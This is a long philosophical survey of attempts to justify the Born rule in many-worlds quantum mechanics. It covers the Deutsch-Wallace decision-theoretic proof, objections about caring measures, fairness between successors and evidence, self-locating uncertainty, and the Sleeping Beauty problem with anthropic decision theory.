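The proof begins with the case where "up" and "down" each have an amplitude of √(1/2). Game A gives Alice a reward if the result is "up", and game B gives her the same reward if it is "down". After either game, her successors can erase every trace of the spin. Both games then lead to the same physical state, in which a branch with the reward and a branch without it each have an amplitude of √(1/2). By state supervenience, she must be indifferent between A followed by erasure and B followed by erasure. Her successors don't mind the erasure, so by diachronic consistency she must also be indifferent between A and B without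 it. She therefore gives "up" and "down" the same weight, 1/2.

People have long used symmetry to argue that each face of a die is equally likely. But in a single world the die lands on only one face, so something about how it was thrown must have broken the symmetry. Wallace thinks the argument works better in a many-worlds universe, where every result happens, so nothing has to break the symmetry.

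Unequal amplitudes require one more step. In game C, "down" has amplitude √(2/3) and brings a reward, while "up" has amplitude √(1/3) and brings nothing. Game D has three results, each with amplitude √(1/3), and two of them bring the reward. By symmetry, each result in D has weight 1/3, so the reward has a total weight of 2/3.

Now suppose that the successor who wins game C makes another measurement, which has two equally weighted results and no effect on her reward. This splits her branch into two, each with an amplitude of √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3):

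| | Amplitudes with the reward | Amplitude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Game C | √(2/3) | √(1/3) |
| Game C with the extra measurement | √(1/3) and √(1/3) | √(1/3) |
| Game D | √(1/3) and √(1/3) | √(1/3) |

Once the successors have erased the other details, the last two rows describe the same state, so Alice must value them equally. Branching indifference and diachronic consistency imply that the extra measurement makes no difference to her. The reward in game C therefore also has a weight of 2/3, the square of its amplitude. Similar steps work for other fractions, and the remaining axioms extend the result to every amplitude.

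The obvious alternative is to count branches and care about each equally. Suppose a measurement has two results and "down" brings a reward worth r. A branch counter values this at r/2. If her successor in the "down" branch then makes a second two-result measurement that doesn't affect the reward, two of the three branches contain the reward, and the value rises to 2r/3. So she wants her successor to make a measurement that the successor herself does not care about. Branch counting therefore cannot satisfy both branching indifference and diachronic consistency.

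There is also no definite number of branches. Wallace points out that one description of the world might contain 100 branches and a more detailed one 10,000. The ratio of "up" to "down" branches can change just as much, but the total weight of each kind stays the same. Greaves adds that branching is usually continuous, because many of the interactions that cause it depend on a particle's position.

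The philosopher David Albert jokingly suggested another rule, on which Alice multiplies each branch's weight by her body mass in it because there is "more of her" where she is fatter. She would then want her successors to gain weight if they won and lose it if they didn't. Her successors would not share this wish, so she might have to hire people to control their diets. Wallace admits that someone who splits only once could have this kind of conflict with a copy without being irrational. But quantum branching happens all the time, and he argues that nobody could carry out a plan while constantly in conflict with their own successors.

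### Does it matter how Alice measures the spin?

Deutsch's original proof relied on an unstated assumption that Wallace named Measurement Neutrality. Under this assumption, a rational agent is indifferent between two games that measure the same quantity on the same quantum state and give the same reward for each result, even if their measuring devices work differently.

Measurement Neutrality is a substantive assumption. Alice could measure a spin with weights of 1/3 for "up" and 2/3 for "down" in two ways. She could measure it directly, or she could link the electron to a second system with three equally weighted results and count the first result as "up" and the other two as "down". If each result counts as one successor, the direct method gives her one "down" successor and the indirect method gives her two. Deutsch used symmetry to show that each result of the indirect measurement has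 a weight of 1/3, so "down" has a weight of 2/3. He needed Measurement Neutrality to conclude that "down" has the same weight when Alice measures the spin directly.

Greaves allows that Measurement Neutrality may be easy to defend if Alice is uncertain which result she will see. The device's inner workings would then matter no more than its colour, as long as it was reliable. But if Alice knows she will have several successors and her weights express how much she cares about each, the device seems to affect how many people she has to care about and what share of them get the reward. Greaves thinks it is not obviously unreasonable to care about that. Telling a branch counter not to care how the device works would just assume she is wrong.

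Greaves still thinks Measurement Neutrality is true, because branch counting is incoherent and nobody has found another plausible systematic rule. But she doesn't think we can use Measurement Neutrality as a starting point. She thinks we should accept the Born rule as a more or less basic principle of rationality, and that the proof shows this position to be coherent.

She compares caring more about successors in high-weight branches to ordinary self-interest. If being the same person consists only in physical and psychological connections, we can ask why anyone should care about a future person connected to them in these ways. The only answer may be that caring about that person is what self-interest is. She thinks a believer in many worlds can give a similar answer when asked why they care more about successors in high-weight branches.

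In his 2009 paper, Wallace derives Measurement Neutrality from his other axioms. This does not settle the disagreement, because someone who cares how many successors she has will reject branching indifference instead. Wallace replies that she could not act on this preference, since branching is uncontrollable and the number of branches is not a real feature of the world. Greaves agrees with him about the number of branches, so the two mainly disagree about how much the proof should persuade someone who does not already accept the Born rule.

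*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) examines the proof's concepts and axioms and concludes that it does not show that believers in many worlds would be rational to follow the Born rule. It also mentions that the proof may be circular, because it uses decoherence to define branches, and decoherence may rely on the Born rule. Greaves mentions a similar problem in a footnote. Branches with extremely low amplitudes might often interfere with each other, and we would need something like probability to justify ignoring them.

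### Preferences about the whole universe

Price's *Probability in the Everett World* describes an agent called Heretic, who knows the real quantum state but weights the branches as though it were a different one. Suppose "up" and "down" have equal amplitudes, but Heretic gives them weights of 1/3 and 2/3. She will prefer game B, which pays on "down", to game A. Erasing the result makes the two final states identical, but this does not change her preference, because she thinks that more of what matters lies on the "down" side when the game is played.

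Heretic therefore rejects state supervenience. Wallace replies that Heretic gives one physical state two different values, depending on how we describe the way it came about. She could say that she cares about a branch's history as well as its final state. But the histories of A and B might differ only for a fraction of a second before the erasure, and she doesn't care what happens during that time. Her weights are logically consistent, but it is hard to think of a reason for having them.

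Price also argues that state supervenience proves too much. All the results of a game belong to the same overall state of the universe, so an agent who cares only about that state should not mind which result she gets. This argument seems less convincing, because Alice can judge an overall state by how well her successors do in it, and the axiom is about her choice between games, not about how each successor should feel once a game is over.

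Price's later paper makes a more general objection. If the many-worlds view is true, the quantum state of the whole universe is real, so people can have preferences about it. Alice might rank possible states directly, without adding up the value of what happens in each branch. The rule "choose the highest sum, weighted by squared amplitude" is itself one way of ranking whole states, and someone who ranks them differently would act against her own preferences by following it. In Price's view, rationality constrains how people act on their preferences but not what they prefer. *Against Self-Location* (2024) quotes Price in support of a similar conclusion, that any caring measure is rational as long as it obeys the laws of probability.

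Greaves had considered this possibility. She accepts that an arbitrary ranking of whole states could be consistent, but says the same is true of an arbitrary ranking of ordinary gambles. Savage's axioms forbid most such rankings of gambles, and many of us accept the axioms because they are intuitive and give sensible advice. She thinks we can impose the Born rule on the same grounds.

Price denies that a many-worlds universe is like an ordinary gamble. An ordinary gamble has only one real outcome, and we are uncertain which it will be. In a many-worlds universe, all the outcomes are real, so Alice can care about an actual collection of lives as a whole. Greaves's reply still works against someone with a random ranking, since most people would find such a ranking bizarre, but it is weaker against an agent who has a reason for ranking the states differently, such as a concern for fairness.

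### Fairness between successors

A weighted sum always allows a large loss for one person if enough other people gain a little. Many people reject this reasoning about groups. For example, they would not kill one hospital patient to give organs to five others. Price thinks Alice's successors are also a group of people, and that she might reasonably want to treat them fairly.

In his example, a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will leaves no child worse off, but many people would think it worse because it is unjust. If the children were seven successors in equally weighted branches, and utility were proportional to money, the first will would be worth 1,000 and the second about 1,086. The second would be worth more under any set of positive weights.

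A preference for equality among successors conflicts with Wallace's axiom of diachronic consistency, as we can see by splitting the decision into two stages. Suppose Alice divides into seven successors who each have $1,000, and six of them then receive an offer of another $100. All six would accept, and by diachronic consistency she should want them to. But if she prefers equality, she must hope that they refuse, so she has to reject the axiom.

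The seventh child can find out what the others inherited and resent it, but successors in different branches can never compare what they have. Someone who dislikes inequality only because of its effects on people therefore has no reason to object to it between branches, so Price's example works only for people who think inequality is bad in itself.

Fairness could lead to several other rules. Alice might refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum for the sake of small benefits to others. She might also buy lottery tickets, because she finds unequal good luck less objectionable than unequal bad luck. Most of her successors would lose a trivial sum, and one would be certain to win the jackpot.

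Wallace replies that Alice can often include such concerns in her utilities. With a weight of 2/3 on "down", signing the olives form was worth 1/3. If she instead gives being force-fed olives a utility of −3, signing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−3) = −1/3, and she should refuse. This protects her "up" successor without changing the weights.

Buchak's formula would give the same decision with the original utilities. If we use branch weights as the probabilities and r(p) = p², signing is worth −1 + (2/3)² × 2 ≈ −0.11. Here r would express extra concern for the worst-off successor, not an attitude to risk. We could not tell from one refusal to sign whether Alice had changed her utilities or her weights, but we could tell from more choices, since weights like Buchak's can conflict with diachronic consistency.

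Changing the utilities does not help with the seven children, because the last child gets $1,000 either way. Alice would have to treat "$1,000 when everyone gets the same" and "$1,000 when others get more" as different rewards. Wallace similarly suggests elsewhere that, for a student who prefers physics to history but would like to do history in half of the branches, history chosen by a quantum process might count as a different reward from history chosen directly. But if the value of every reward depended on what happened in the other branches, we could not offer Alice the same reward in two different games, so we could not find her weights.

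Alice might also refuse to let any successor suffer terribly, however low the weight of the branch. She would then rather have all her successors go hungry than have nearly all of them get chocolate while those in a branch with a weight of one in a trillion are tortured, and no smaller weight would change her mind. This preference violates continuity. Wallace thinks the physical case for continuity is very strong, because nobody can control their actions with perfect precision. But he says the main purpose of continuity in the proof is to rule out infinite utilities, and a more complicated version of the Born rule could allow for them.

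At a conference in 2007, Greaves gave a different reply. She pointed out that all of Alice's successors are Alice, just as every possible outcome of an ordinary choice under uncertainty is hers. The seven children are separate people, and Greaves held that this is why fairness applies to them and not to Alice's successors.

Price answers that the only "me" who matters in decision theory is the person making the choice. A parent can gamble on behalf of their children, and a dying person can plan for a future without them, so it makes no difference whether the people affected are later versions of the chooser. This is true of decision theory as a formal tool, but it does not fully answer Greaves. Most of us think a person may accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, but may not impose the same loss on a stranger to benefit someone else. Alice's successors are in some ways like one person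 at different times and in other ways like strangers. Each is connected to Alice as closely as her future self would ordinarily be, but the one who eats the olives will never taste the chocolate.

### Legless at Bondi

Price asks why a low weight should make a successor matter less, even if a weighted sum is the right kind of rule. Suppose a shark bites off Price's right leg, and a hospital offers to replace it with a reversed copy of his left leg. The operation carries a small risk that he will lose his other leg or die under the anaesthetic, but it seems rational to accept.

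On the way to the operation, he learns that the surgeons will actually copy his whole body, remove the copy's good right leg and attach it to him. He will have two legs, and a legless twin will wake up in another ward. When the twin complains, the staff will hand him the consent form on which "he" accepted the risk of ending up like this.

Price is now much less happy to go ahead. The certainty that he will be the one who gets the leg does not help, and learning that the other ward is in another branch with a very low weight does not seem to help either.

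In the original operation, he could ignore the unlucky patient because that patient would probably never exist. Price thinks we normally give less weight to improbable outcomes for this reason, since the weights reflect our confidence about which outcomes will be real. A believer in many worlds can't use this reason, because the legless twin certainly exists and his pain is real however low the weight of his branch. Greaves therefore needs a measure that justifies caring less about the twin, as confidence that he won't exist would, but is compatible with being certain that he does.

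Her paper suggests that a low-weight successor is just as real as any other, but that we can say there is less of him. Price does not see why this should matter. If we care about someone's suffering because he exists, it is unclear why we should care less because he exists to a smaller degree.

Greaves can still hold that the link between branch weight and concern needs no further justification. She cites David Papineau, who argued that demanding one is a double standard, because nobody has explained why objective probabilities should guide us in a single world either. We want good things to happen, and an action that makes them probable may still fail to bring them about.

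Price thinks we can explain why ordinary probabilities should guide our choices. He compares them to a map on which people have marked where to find food and water. It would be odd to ask why someone who accepts the map should use it to look for food, because that is what it is for. Similarly, a probability is a number for use when we do not know which outcome is real. Alice knows that both outcomes are real, so she does not need such a number, and we cannot assume that branch weights should determine how much she cares about each branch.

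This reply depends on Price's view of what probability is. Wallace disagrees with that view in his 2026 chapter, where he argues that, if quantum mechanics is correct, objective probabilities either are branch weights or depend entirely on them. If so, people who bet on when an atom would decay have always relied on branch weights. They were mistaken only in thinking that the other outcomes would not happen.

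Price admits that he has no complete rule to replace the Born rule. He suggests, as one option, giving every possible outcome an equal claim on our concern, without counting branches or comparing weights. But Alice could not decide whether to sign the form on this basis alone, because one successor would benefit and another would suffer whatever the weights were. Nor would it distinguish an operation that leaves a legless twin in branches with half of the total weight from one that does so in branches with a billionth of it. Most people who came to believe in many worlds would probably still prefer the second operation, which suggests that they would give branch weight some importance even if they could not say why.

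## Whether branch weights can do the work of belief

Probabilities guide choices, but they also connect theories with evidence. Physicists accept quantum mechanics largely because the results of repeated experiments occur about as often as the Born rule implies. A result supports a theory over its rivals if the theory gave that result a higher probability than they did.

If Alice's branch weights express how much she cares about her successors, it is hard to see how they could also make her experimental results count as evidence for or against a many-worlds theory. Such a theory implies that every possible result happens on some branch, so it would fit whatever she saw. How much she cares about the person who sees a result has no obvious bearing on whether the theory is true. Greaves's *On the Everettian epistemic problem* quotes the philosopher David Baker, who found it unclear how any experiment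 could confirm "predictions" about how much to care. Without an answer, believers in many worlds would lose their evidence for quantum mechanics, and with it their reason to believe in the branches.

### Two theories and a spin

Suppose Alice is about to measure a spin and has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, M and C. According to M, the world branches, and "down" has a weight of 0.8 and "up" a weight of 0.2. According to C, there is only one world, and each result has a chance of 0.5.

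One obvious approach is to use Bayes's rule and give each result a probability of 1 under M, since both are certain to happen. If Alice sees "down", her credence in M becomes

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

If she sees "up", the same calculation again raises her credence in M to 2/3. After ten measurements, her odds on M would be 1,024 to 1 whatever she had seen. Greaves calls this method Naive Conditionalization and thinks the result is absurd enough to refute it, although Price sees more in its favor.

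Greaves proposes multiplying Alice's credence in M by the branch weights, just as we would multiply her credence in C by the chances:

| | "Down" | "Up" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.50 |

If Alice sees "down", she discards the "up" column and rescales the "down" column, so her credence in M rises to 0.40/0.65 ≈ 0.62. If she sees "up", it falls to 0.10/0.35 ≈ 0.29. Eight "downs" in ten measurements would raise her credence to about 0.87, and five would lower it to about 0.10. A one-world theory with a 0.8 chance of "down" would gain and lose support in exactly the same way.

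Before the measurement, the 0.40 in the table is Alice's credence in M multiplied by how much she would care about the "down" branch. It is not her credence in anything, since she is 50% confident in M and, if M is true, sure that "down" will happen. Greaves calls such numbers quasi-credences. They are decision weights that mix belief with concern, and Greaves claims that agents should update them on evidence as if they were pure belief.

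Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, turned this idea into an account of evidence that covers both kinds of theory without assuming that either is correct. The account also has to cover experimenters who do not start with two precise candidates for the weights. *Everett's Missing Postulate and the Born Rule* (2019) explains that Greaves and Myrvold used a theorem by Bruno de Finetti about repeated experiments. If Alice thinks the order of the results does not matter, she will bet as though each result had a fixed but unknown probability, which she gradually learns from how often that result comes up. This unknown number is a chance in a one-world theory and a branch weight in a many-worlds theory.

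### From bets to evidence

One of Greaves's arguments for her rule is about bets. She assumes that Alice already chooses by her quasi-credences. Suppose Alice updates by Naive Conditionalization. Before the measurement, she would accept 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if M is true. Afterwards, whatever she saw, she would pay up to 67 cents to buy it back, losing up to 17 cents on every branch. A bookmaker who knew her plans could exploit any other departure from Greaves's rule with a suitable set of bets.

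Greaves acknowledges that losing money is not obviously a fault in someone's beliefs, so she adds an argument about the value of having good beliefs. In a one-world theory, updating by Bayes's rule leads to the best beliefs on average. In a many-worlds theory, the same calculation favours her rule, because it leads to good beliefs on the branches Alice cares about most. This will not reassure a successor on a low-weight branch, who may end up with very inaccurate beliefs by following the rule.

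The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a related objection. How much someone cared about a branch yesterday seems irrelevant to what a person on that branch should believe today. For experiments that took place before we were born, we had no earlier self who could have cared.

Greaves replies that an observer who has not yet looked at the result is uncertain which branch she is on. She can take it as basic that her credences should match the branch weights, much as other physicists take it as basic that credences should match chances. The arguments about bets and good beliefs then show that Alice's choices before the measurement fit her beliefs after it. The reply is reasonable, but it makes caring much less important to the account, because the observer's uncertainty now connects the theory with the evidence.

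### Kent's toy universes

Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, tests the link between caring and evidence in imaginary universes that are much simpler than quantum ones. Advanced beings run a simulated world that contains a red button. When an inhabitant presses it, the beings delete that world and start several successors, which are identical except that a machine has printed a 0 on a tape in some and a 1 in others. The inhabitants assume that each digit has a fixed weight and use Greaves and Myrvold's method to estimate it. Kent describes four versions:

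| Universe | What each press creates | Weight of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weightless | One world with each digit | None |
| Decorative | One world with each digit, and a number written in each sky | The number in the sky |
| Replicating | Three worlds with a 0 and one with a 1 | 3/4 |
| Qualia-enhancing | One world with each digit, but all feelings are three times as intense where the digit is 0 | 3/4 |

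In the weightless universe, an inhabitant who sees 700 zeros in 1,000 presses will conclude that 0 has a weight of about 0.7, and another who sees 400 zeros will conclude that it is about 0.4. Each knows that the other exists, but the weights each has inferred give nearly all the importance to tapes like their own, so each thinks the other's evidence hardly counts. Both are wrong, since there are no weights. In the decorative universe, the numbers exist and add up to 1, but they give nobody a reason to act or believe in any particular way.

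A defender of Greaves and Myrvold could answer that a person in a single lawless world would also mistake frequencies for chances. Kent thinks that case is different, because the person's theory would at least fit every result that occurred. The inhabitants of the weightless universe know that other people have seen results that don't fit their theory.

Kent also describes a universe in which the beings create a secret and varying number of copies with each digit. They write a number in each copy and promise that the numbers in all the copies with a given digit will add up to a fixed share. The inhabitants would like to treat all their successors equally, but they don't know how many there will be. The only consistent way to value individual worlds is to use the numbers, although a world with a larger number does not matter more. Wallace had argued that nobody could act on a preference about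 the number of branches. Kent's example suggests that even if Wallace is right, this does not show that branch weights are what matters.

The replicating and qualia-enhancing universes show the difference between how much to care about a successor and what evidence to expect. After 100 presses in the replicating universe, about 98% of the worlds have between 65 and 85 zeros on their tapes, so nearly all inhabitants infer roughly the right weight. In the qualia-enhancing universe, only about 0.2% of the worlds have that many zeros, and most inhabitants see around 50. If they knew how their universe worked, they could sensibly care three times as much about a successor whose pleasures and pains were three times as strong, but they would have no reason to expect more zeros. Kent concludes that a "caring measure" is not necessarily an "explanatory counting measure", and that a theory needs the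 latter to explain why we see the results we do.

Suppose an inhabitant has credence 0.5 in the theory that a 0 triples the intensity of feelings and 0.5 in the theory that it makes no difference. If she used her concern as a branch weight, seeing a 0 would raise her credence in the first theory to 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. But seeing a 0 should not change her credence, because both theories imply one world with each digit and, by assumption, she cannot detect the change in her feelings.

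The argument from bets does not help her here. Kent points out that we can always redescribe a more important branch as one with larger utilities, just as we could explain Mr Smith's choices about his wife's operation by his utilities instead of his beliefs. The inhabitant could bet on the first theory as though its probability were 0.6 while her credence stayed at 0.5, because money would be worth more to her if the theory were true. She would still avoid a certain loss.

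These examples show that concern alone cannot turn a weight into evidence, but they leave open whether the weights in quantum mechanics only measure concern. *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) argues that we should identify those weights with chances. If that is right, why they bear on evidence is no more mysterious than why chances do in any other theory.

### After the measurement, before the look

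After a measurement, each Alice is on one branch and may not know which. This is self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing who one is, what time it is or which branch one is on, even when one knows everything else about the world. Alice can now be right or wrong about which branch she is on, and she can find out by looking at the dial.

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, base their account of probability on this interval. They agree with Greaves that, before the measurement, someone who knows the quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about.

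If Alice gave every branch the same credence, a further split would change her credences, just as it changed the value a branch counter put on a reward. Suppose "up" and "down" have equal amplitudes, and an "up" result triggers a two-result measurement of her friend Bob's particle. If she counted branches, her credence in "up" would then rise from 1/2 to 2/3 before she had looked at anything, although nothing more had happened to her own particle or detector.

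Sebens and Carroll rule this out with their Epistemic Separability Principle. Roughly, it requires that Alice's credences about the result in one local system do not depend on changes that affect only the rest of the universe. They illustrate it with two displays that respond to the same spin measurement, in which both results have equal amplitudes. One display shows a heart or a diamond, and the other shows a club or a spade. An engineer can wire the displays together in two ways:

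| | One branch | The other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiring | Heart and club | Diamond and spade |
| Swapped wiring | Heart and spade | Diamond and club |

The swap changes only what the second display shows, so Alice's credence in a heart should be the same under both wirings. Her credence in a spade should also be the same under both, by the same principle, because the first display is part of the second display's surroundings. Under the swapped wiring, the heart and the spade are on the same branch, so she should give them equal credence. She should therefore give them equal credence under the original wiring too, where they are on different branches, which means a credence of 1/2 for each branch.

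Sebens and Carroll extend the argument to unequal amplitudes and conclude that the Born rule is the only rational way for Alice to set her credences. Like the Deutsch-Wallace proof, the argument relies on symmetry, but it concerns what Alice should believe and makes no assumptions about her preferences. If it works, confirmation becomes straightforward, because the 0.40 in the earlier table is then Alice's real credence, before she looks at the result, that M is true and that she is on the "down" branch.

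The argument assumes that the whole world splits as soon as any part of it does, so that there are two Alices before news of the result reaches her. Sebens and Carroll note that Wallace favours a version of the view that a person splits only when the difference affects her. In that case, Alice might have no time to be uncertain. She might also have no time if she sees the result immediately. Greaves answers this second worry by arguing that if updating works normally after any period of uncertainty, however short, it should still work when the period shrinks to nothing.

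### Believing afterwards, caring beforehand

Self-locating uncertainty arises only after the measurement, so it cannot explain how Alice should bet beforehand. In 2019, Kelvin McQueen and Lev Vaidman combined this uncertainty with concern for one's successors. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (Baxter 2026) summarises their view. They postulate that the probability of being on a branch is its squared amplitude, rather than trying to derive the Born rule. On their view, Alice is not uncertain before a measurement, and she acts out of concern for her successors.

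One of their examples illustrates the later uncertainty. Alice sleeps through the measurement, and a machine moves her to one of two identical rooms depending on the result. When she wakes, she does not know which room she is in, even if she knows that another Alice is waking in the other.

We can apply this to the form that gives Alice's "up" successor olives and her "down" successor chocolate. If "down" has a weight of 2/3, each successor wakes with a credence of 2/3 that she will get the chocolate. For each of them, the form has an expected utility of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3, so each is glad Alice signed it. On this reading, Alice's concern gives her a reason to consider her successors' interests, and the weights come from their credences.

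This seems a better explanation than a basic rule about how much to care. But it still has to explain why Alice should go by what her successors would want while they are ignorant. She knows that one of them will get olives and wish she hadn't signed, and Price's concern for that successor doesn't disappear because the successor was briefly optimistic.

### The dispute in 2026

Adlam and Barandes argue that believers in many worlds could obtain the Born rule only by postulating it, deducing it or inferring it from past experience, and that none of these can work. Against Sebens and Carroll, they extend their point about the jar of marbles to symmetry. A round dartboard looks the same from every angle, but we can't infer from this anything about where a dart will land unless we know something about how people throw. They think symmetry between branches is no reason for equal credences, because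 nothing selects a branch.

This is a serious objection to deriving credences from symmetry alone, but it may not remove the uncertainty. Whether or not anything selected her, an Alice who wakes in an unmarked room does not know where she is, and she needs some credence about that to bet.

Adlam and Barandes also deny that a bookmaker can guarantee that Alice will lose money. On some branches, the bookmaker will spontaneously fail to carry out the plan. Ignoring these branches as improbable would treat their weights as probabilities, which is justified only if the argument has already succeeded.

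One objection to postulating the Born rule is that branches are not basic ingredients of the theory. They emerge from the quantum state, much as tables emerge from chemistry, and we could not add to chemistry an axiom that all tables are yellow.

Baxter defends the postulate that branch weights are objective probabilities about the records that an observer's future continuations will have. The postulate changes no physical facts, since the quantum state already fixes the weights. One-world theories in which measurements have random results also have to postulate the Born rule, so Baxter thinks it is unfair to demand a derivation only from people who believe in many worlds.

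To show what the probabilities are about, Baxter imagines dealing the four aces from a pack to four players. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has only a one in four chance of getting it. Baxter acknowledges that the players are separate people before the deal, whereas there is only one Alice before the measurement. She cannot wonder which player she is, and Baxter argues that probability does not require her to. It is still hard to say what she is ignorant of before the measurement. The analogy works better afterwards, when each Alice has a record she has not read. The evidence also arrives then, so ignorance at that point may be enough for confirmation.

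The two sides also disagree about whether past results can support predictions. Adlam and Barandes say that only very rare branches have the regularities the Born rule describes, and that every possible future follows every possible past. Baxter replies that branches with these regularities are rare only if we count all branches equally.

Suppose result A has a weight of 0.9 and B has a weight of 0.1. Fewer than one in a trillion of the possible sequences of 100 results contain between 85 and 95 As, but together they have about 94% of the total weight. If the weights are probabilities, an observer should expect to see such a sequence, and seeing one supports the theory. Baxter's reply therefore depends on the postulate, as he accepts, and cannot persuade someone who rejects it.

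In *Conquering Mount Everett*, another 2026 paper, Khawaja defends a form of branch counting called Indexed Branch-Counting. He argues that it makes self-locating credences more defensible on grounds of accuracy, and he answers the objection that there is no definite number of branches. He accepts that observers can have credences about their branch, but because his rule conflicts with the Born rule, he denies that these should match the branch weights. If we instead gave equal credence to every sequence of As and Bs, many worlds would lead us to expect about 50 As in 100 measurements, and the 90 or so that physicists actually see would count heavily against the theory.

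## Betting when there may be several of you

Before her measurement, Alice knew that she would have several successors. An agent could also be unsure how many copies of her exist, or how many times she will face the same choice. Her bets then depend on how she values the other copies and on whether she expects them to bet as she does. Philosophers disagree about whether such bets also reflect a belief, and they usually debate this using a story about a woman who wakes up either once or twice.

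### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga presented the puzzle in a 2000 paper. On Sunday, researchers explain an experiment to Beauty, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. The wakings feel exactly alike, so she can't tell which day it is. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

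Halfers say Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. David Lewis argued that she learns nothing relevant when she wakes, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once. If the coin landed tails, it could equally well be Monday or Tuesday, so tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday each get a credence of 1/4.

Thirders say 1/3. Elga agreed that the two tails wakings are equally likely. He then asked what Beauty should think if the researchers told her it was Monday. They wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday night to toss it. A fair coin that hasn't been tossed is as likely to land heads as tails, so "heads and Monday" is as likely as "tails and Monday". All three possibilities therefore have probability 1/3.

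| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each answer follows from a general rule, as Armstrong (2017) explains in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives each possible world its ordinary probability, then treats the observer as a random member of a chosen class of observers within that world. If the class is Beauty's wakings, the result is 1/2. The self-indication assumption (SIA) treats her as a random member of all the observers she might be, across all possible worlds. There are three such wakings, each in a world with an ordinary probability of 1/2, so each gets 1/3. SIA therefore favours worlds with more observers like her. If tails led to 99 wakings, her credence in tails would be 99%.

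On Lewis's answer, if Beauty learns that it is Monday and follows Bayes's rule, her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. This is awkward because the researchers may not have tossed the coin yet. "Double halfers" avoid the increase by keeping her credence at 1/2, but they have to give up Bayes's rule for news about what day it is.

*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) reports that most published positions are thirder, and gives an argument for 1/3 that involves no bets. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she knows that it is Monday or Tuesday but has no evidence about the toss, so she gives each of the four combinations of day and toss a credence of 1/4. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out "heads and Tuesday". The other three remain equally likely, so her credence in heads is 1/3. A halfer could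 object that Beauty does not reason in her sleep in the original problem.

*Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) challenges Lewis's claim that waking is uninformative by adding an outsider, Prince Probability, who may or may not meet Beauty. Suppose he visits on one of the two days at random and finds her awake. The chance of this was 50% if the coin landed heads and 100% if it landed tails, so his credence in heads should fall to 1/3. A halfer can reply that the prince might have found Beauty asleep, whereas she could never have found herself asleep. On that view, though, the two could share everything they know and still disagree about the coin.

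*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) defends the halfers. In one example, a game pays 1 unit on heads and 2 on tails. A third of a player's long-run winnings come from heads, but nobody would conclude that heads has a probability of 1/3. Zhang thinks that counting wakings confuses an event's weight with its probability in the same way.

Another example, from the physicist Berry Groisman, supports both answers. An experimenter puts one green ball in a box whenever a coin lands heads and two red balls whenever it lands tails. The probability of putting in a green ball is 1/2, but after many tosses, the probability of picking one out is 1/3. Groisman thinks Beauty's question is more like picking a ball, and Zhang thinks it is more like putting one in. But nobody picks Beauty's waking the way someone picks a ball from the box. Adlam and Barandes made the same complaint about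 branches with their jar of marbles.

### A coupon that pays on tails

Armstrong works out how Beauty should bet without first deciding what she should believe. Each time she wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. We assume that every pound is worth the same to her.

On Sunday, Beauty can ask what she would like her later selves to do. If their policy is to buy, she will lose x once if the coin lands heads and gain 1 − x twice if it lands tails. If she cares about her total winnings, this policy is worth

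½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she wants to buy at any price below £2/3, or about 67p. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, the second gain on tails adds nothing. The policy is then worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she wants to buy only below 50p. In both cases, Armstrong assumes that she can bind herself on Sunday to do what she then prefers, as long as her later selves share her preferences.

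The only probability in these sums is the 1/2 that everyone assigns to the coin on Sunday, so an observer could learn from Beauty's price only whether she adds or averages her winnings. An observer who took the price as her credence in tails would call her a thirder if she cared about the total and a halfer if she cared about the average.

It would be odd for a woman with one bank account to care about the average, because she can spend both wins on Wednesday. Averaging is more natural if a machine creates one person when the coin lands heads and two people in separate rooms when it lands tails. Someone who wants people to be well off on average would not think two winners better than one.

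An averager's price also depends on whose welfare she includes. If she averages over herself, any copy and n other people who are not betting, she should buy below

2(1 + n) / (4 + 3n)

which is 50p when n is 0, about 57p when n is 1 and about 66p when n is 100. The other people have nothing to do with the coin. Armstrong compares this with a familiar problem for SSA, whose probabilities change when we widen the class of observers.

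Even selfish people can disagree about what price to accept. Suppose the machine creates either Beauty or an otherwise identical woman called Snow White, with equal chances, if the coin lands heads, and creates both if it lands tails. If Beauty cares only about the person with her own body, she loses nothing when only Snow White exists. Her expected gain from buying at a price of £x is ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), so she buys below 67p. If she instead thinks that anyone with her mind is her, provided there is only one such person, she counts Snow White's loss as her own and buys only below 50p.

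Armstrong concludes that the odds at which Beauty should bet depend on her preferences, especially on how much her copies care about each other. He thinks probability is the wrong tool for such problems. His alternative, anthropic decision theory, uses only the ordinary probabilities of the worlds and the assumption that the copies' decisions are linked. This assumption is self-fulfilling, because copies who both believe they will decide alike reason in the same way and so do decide alike.

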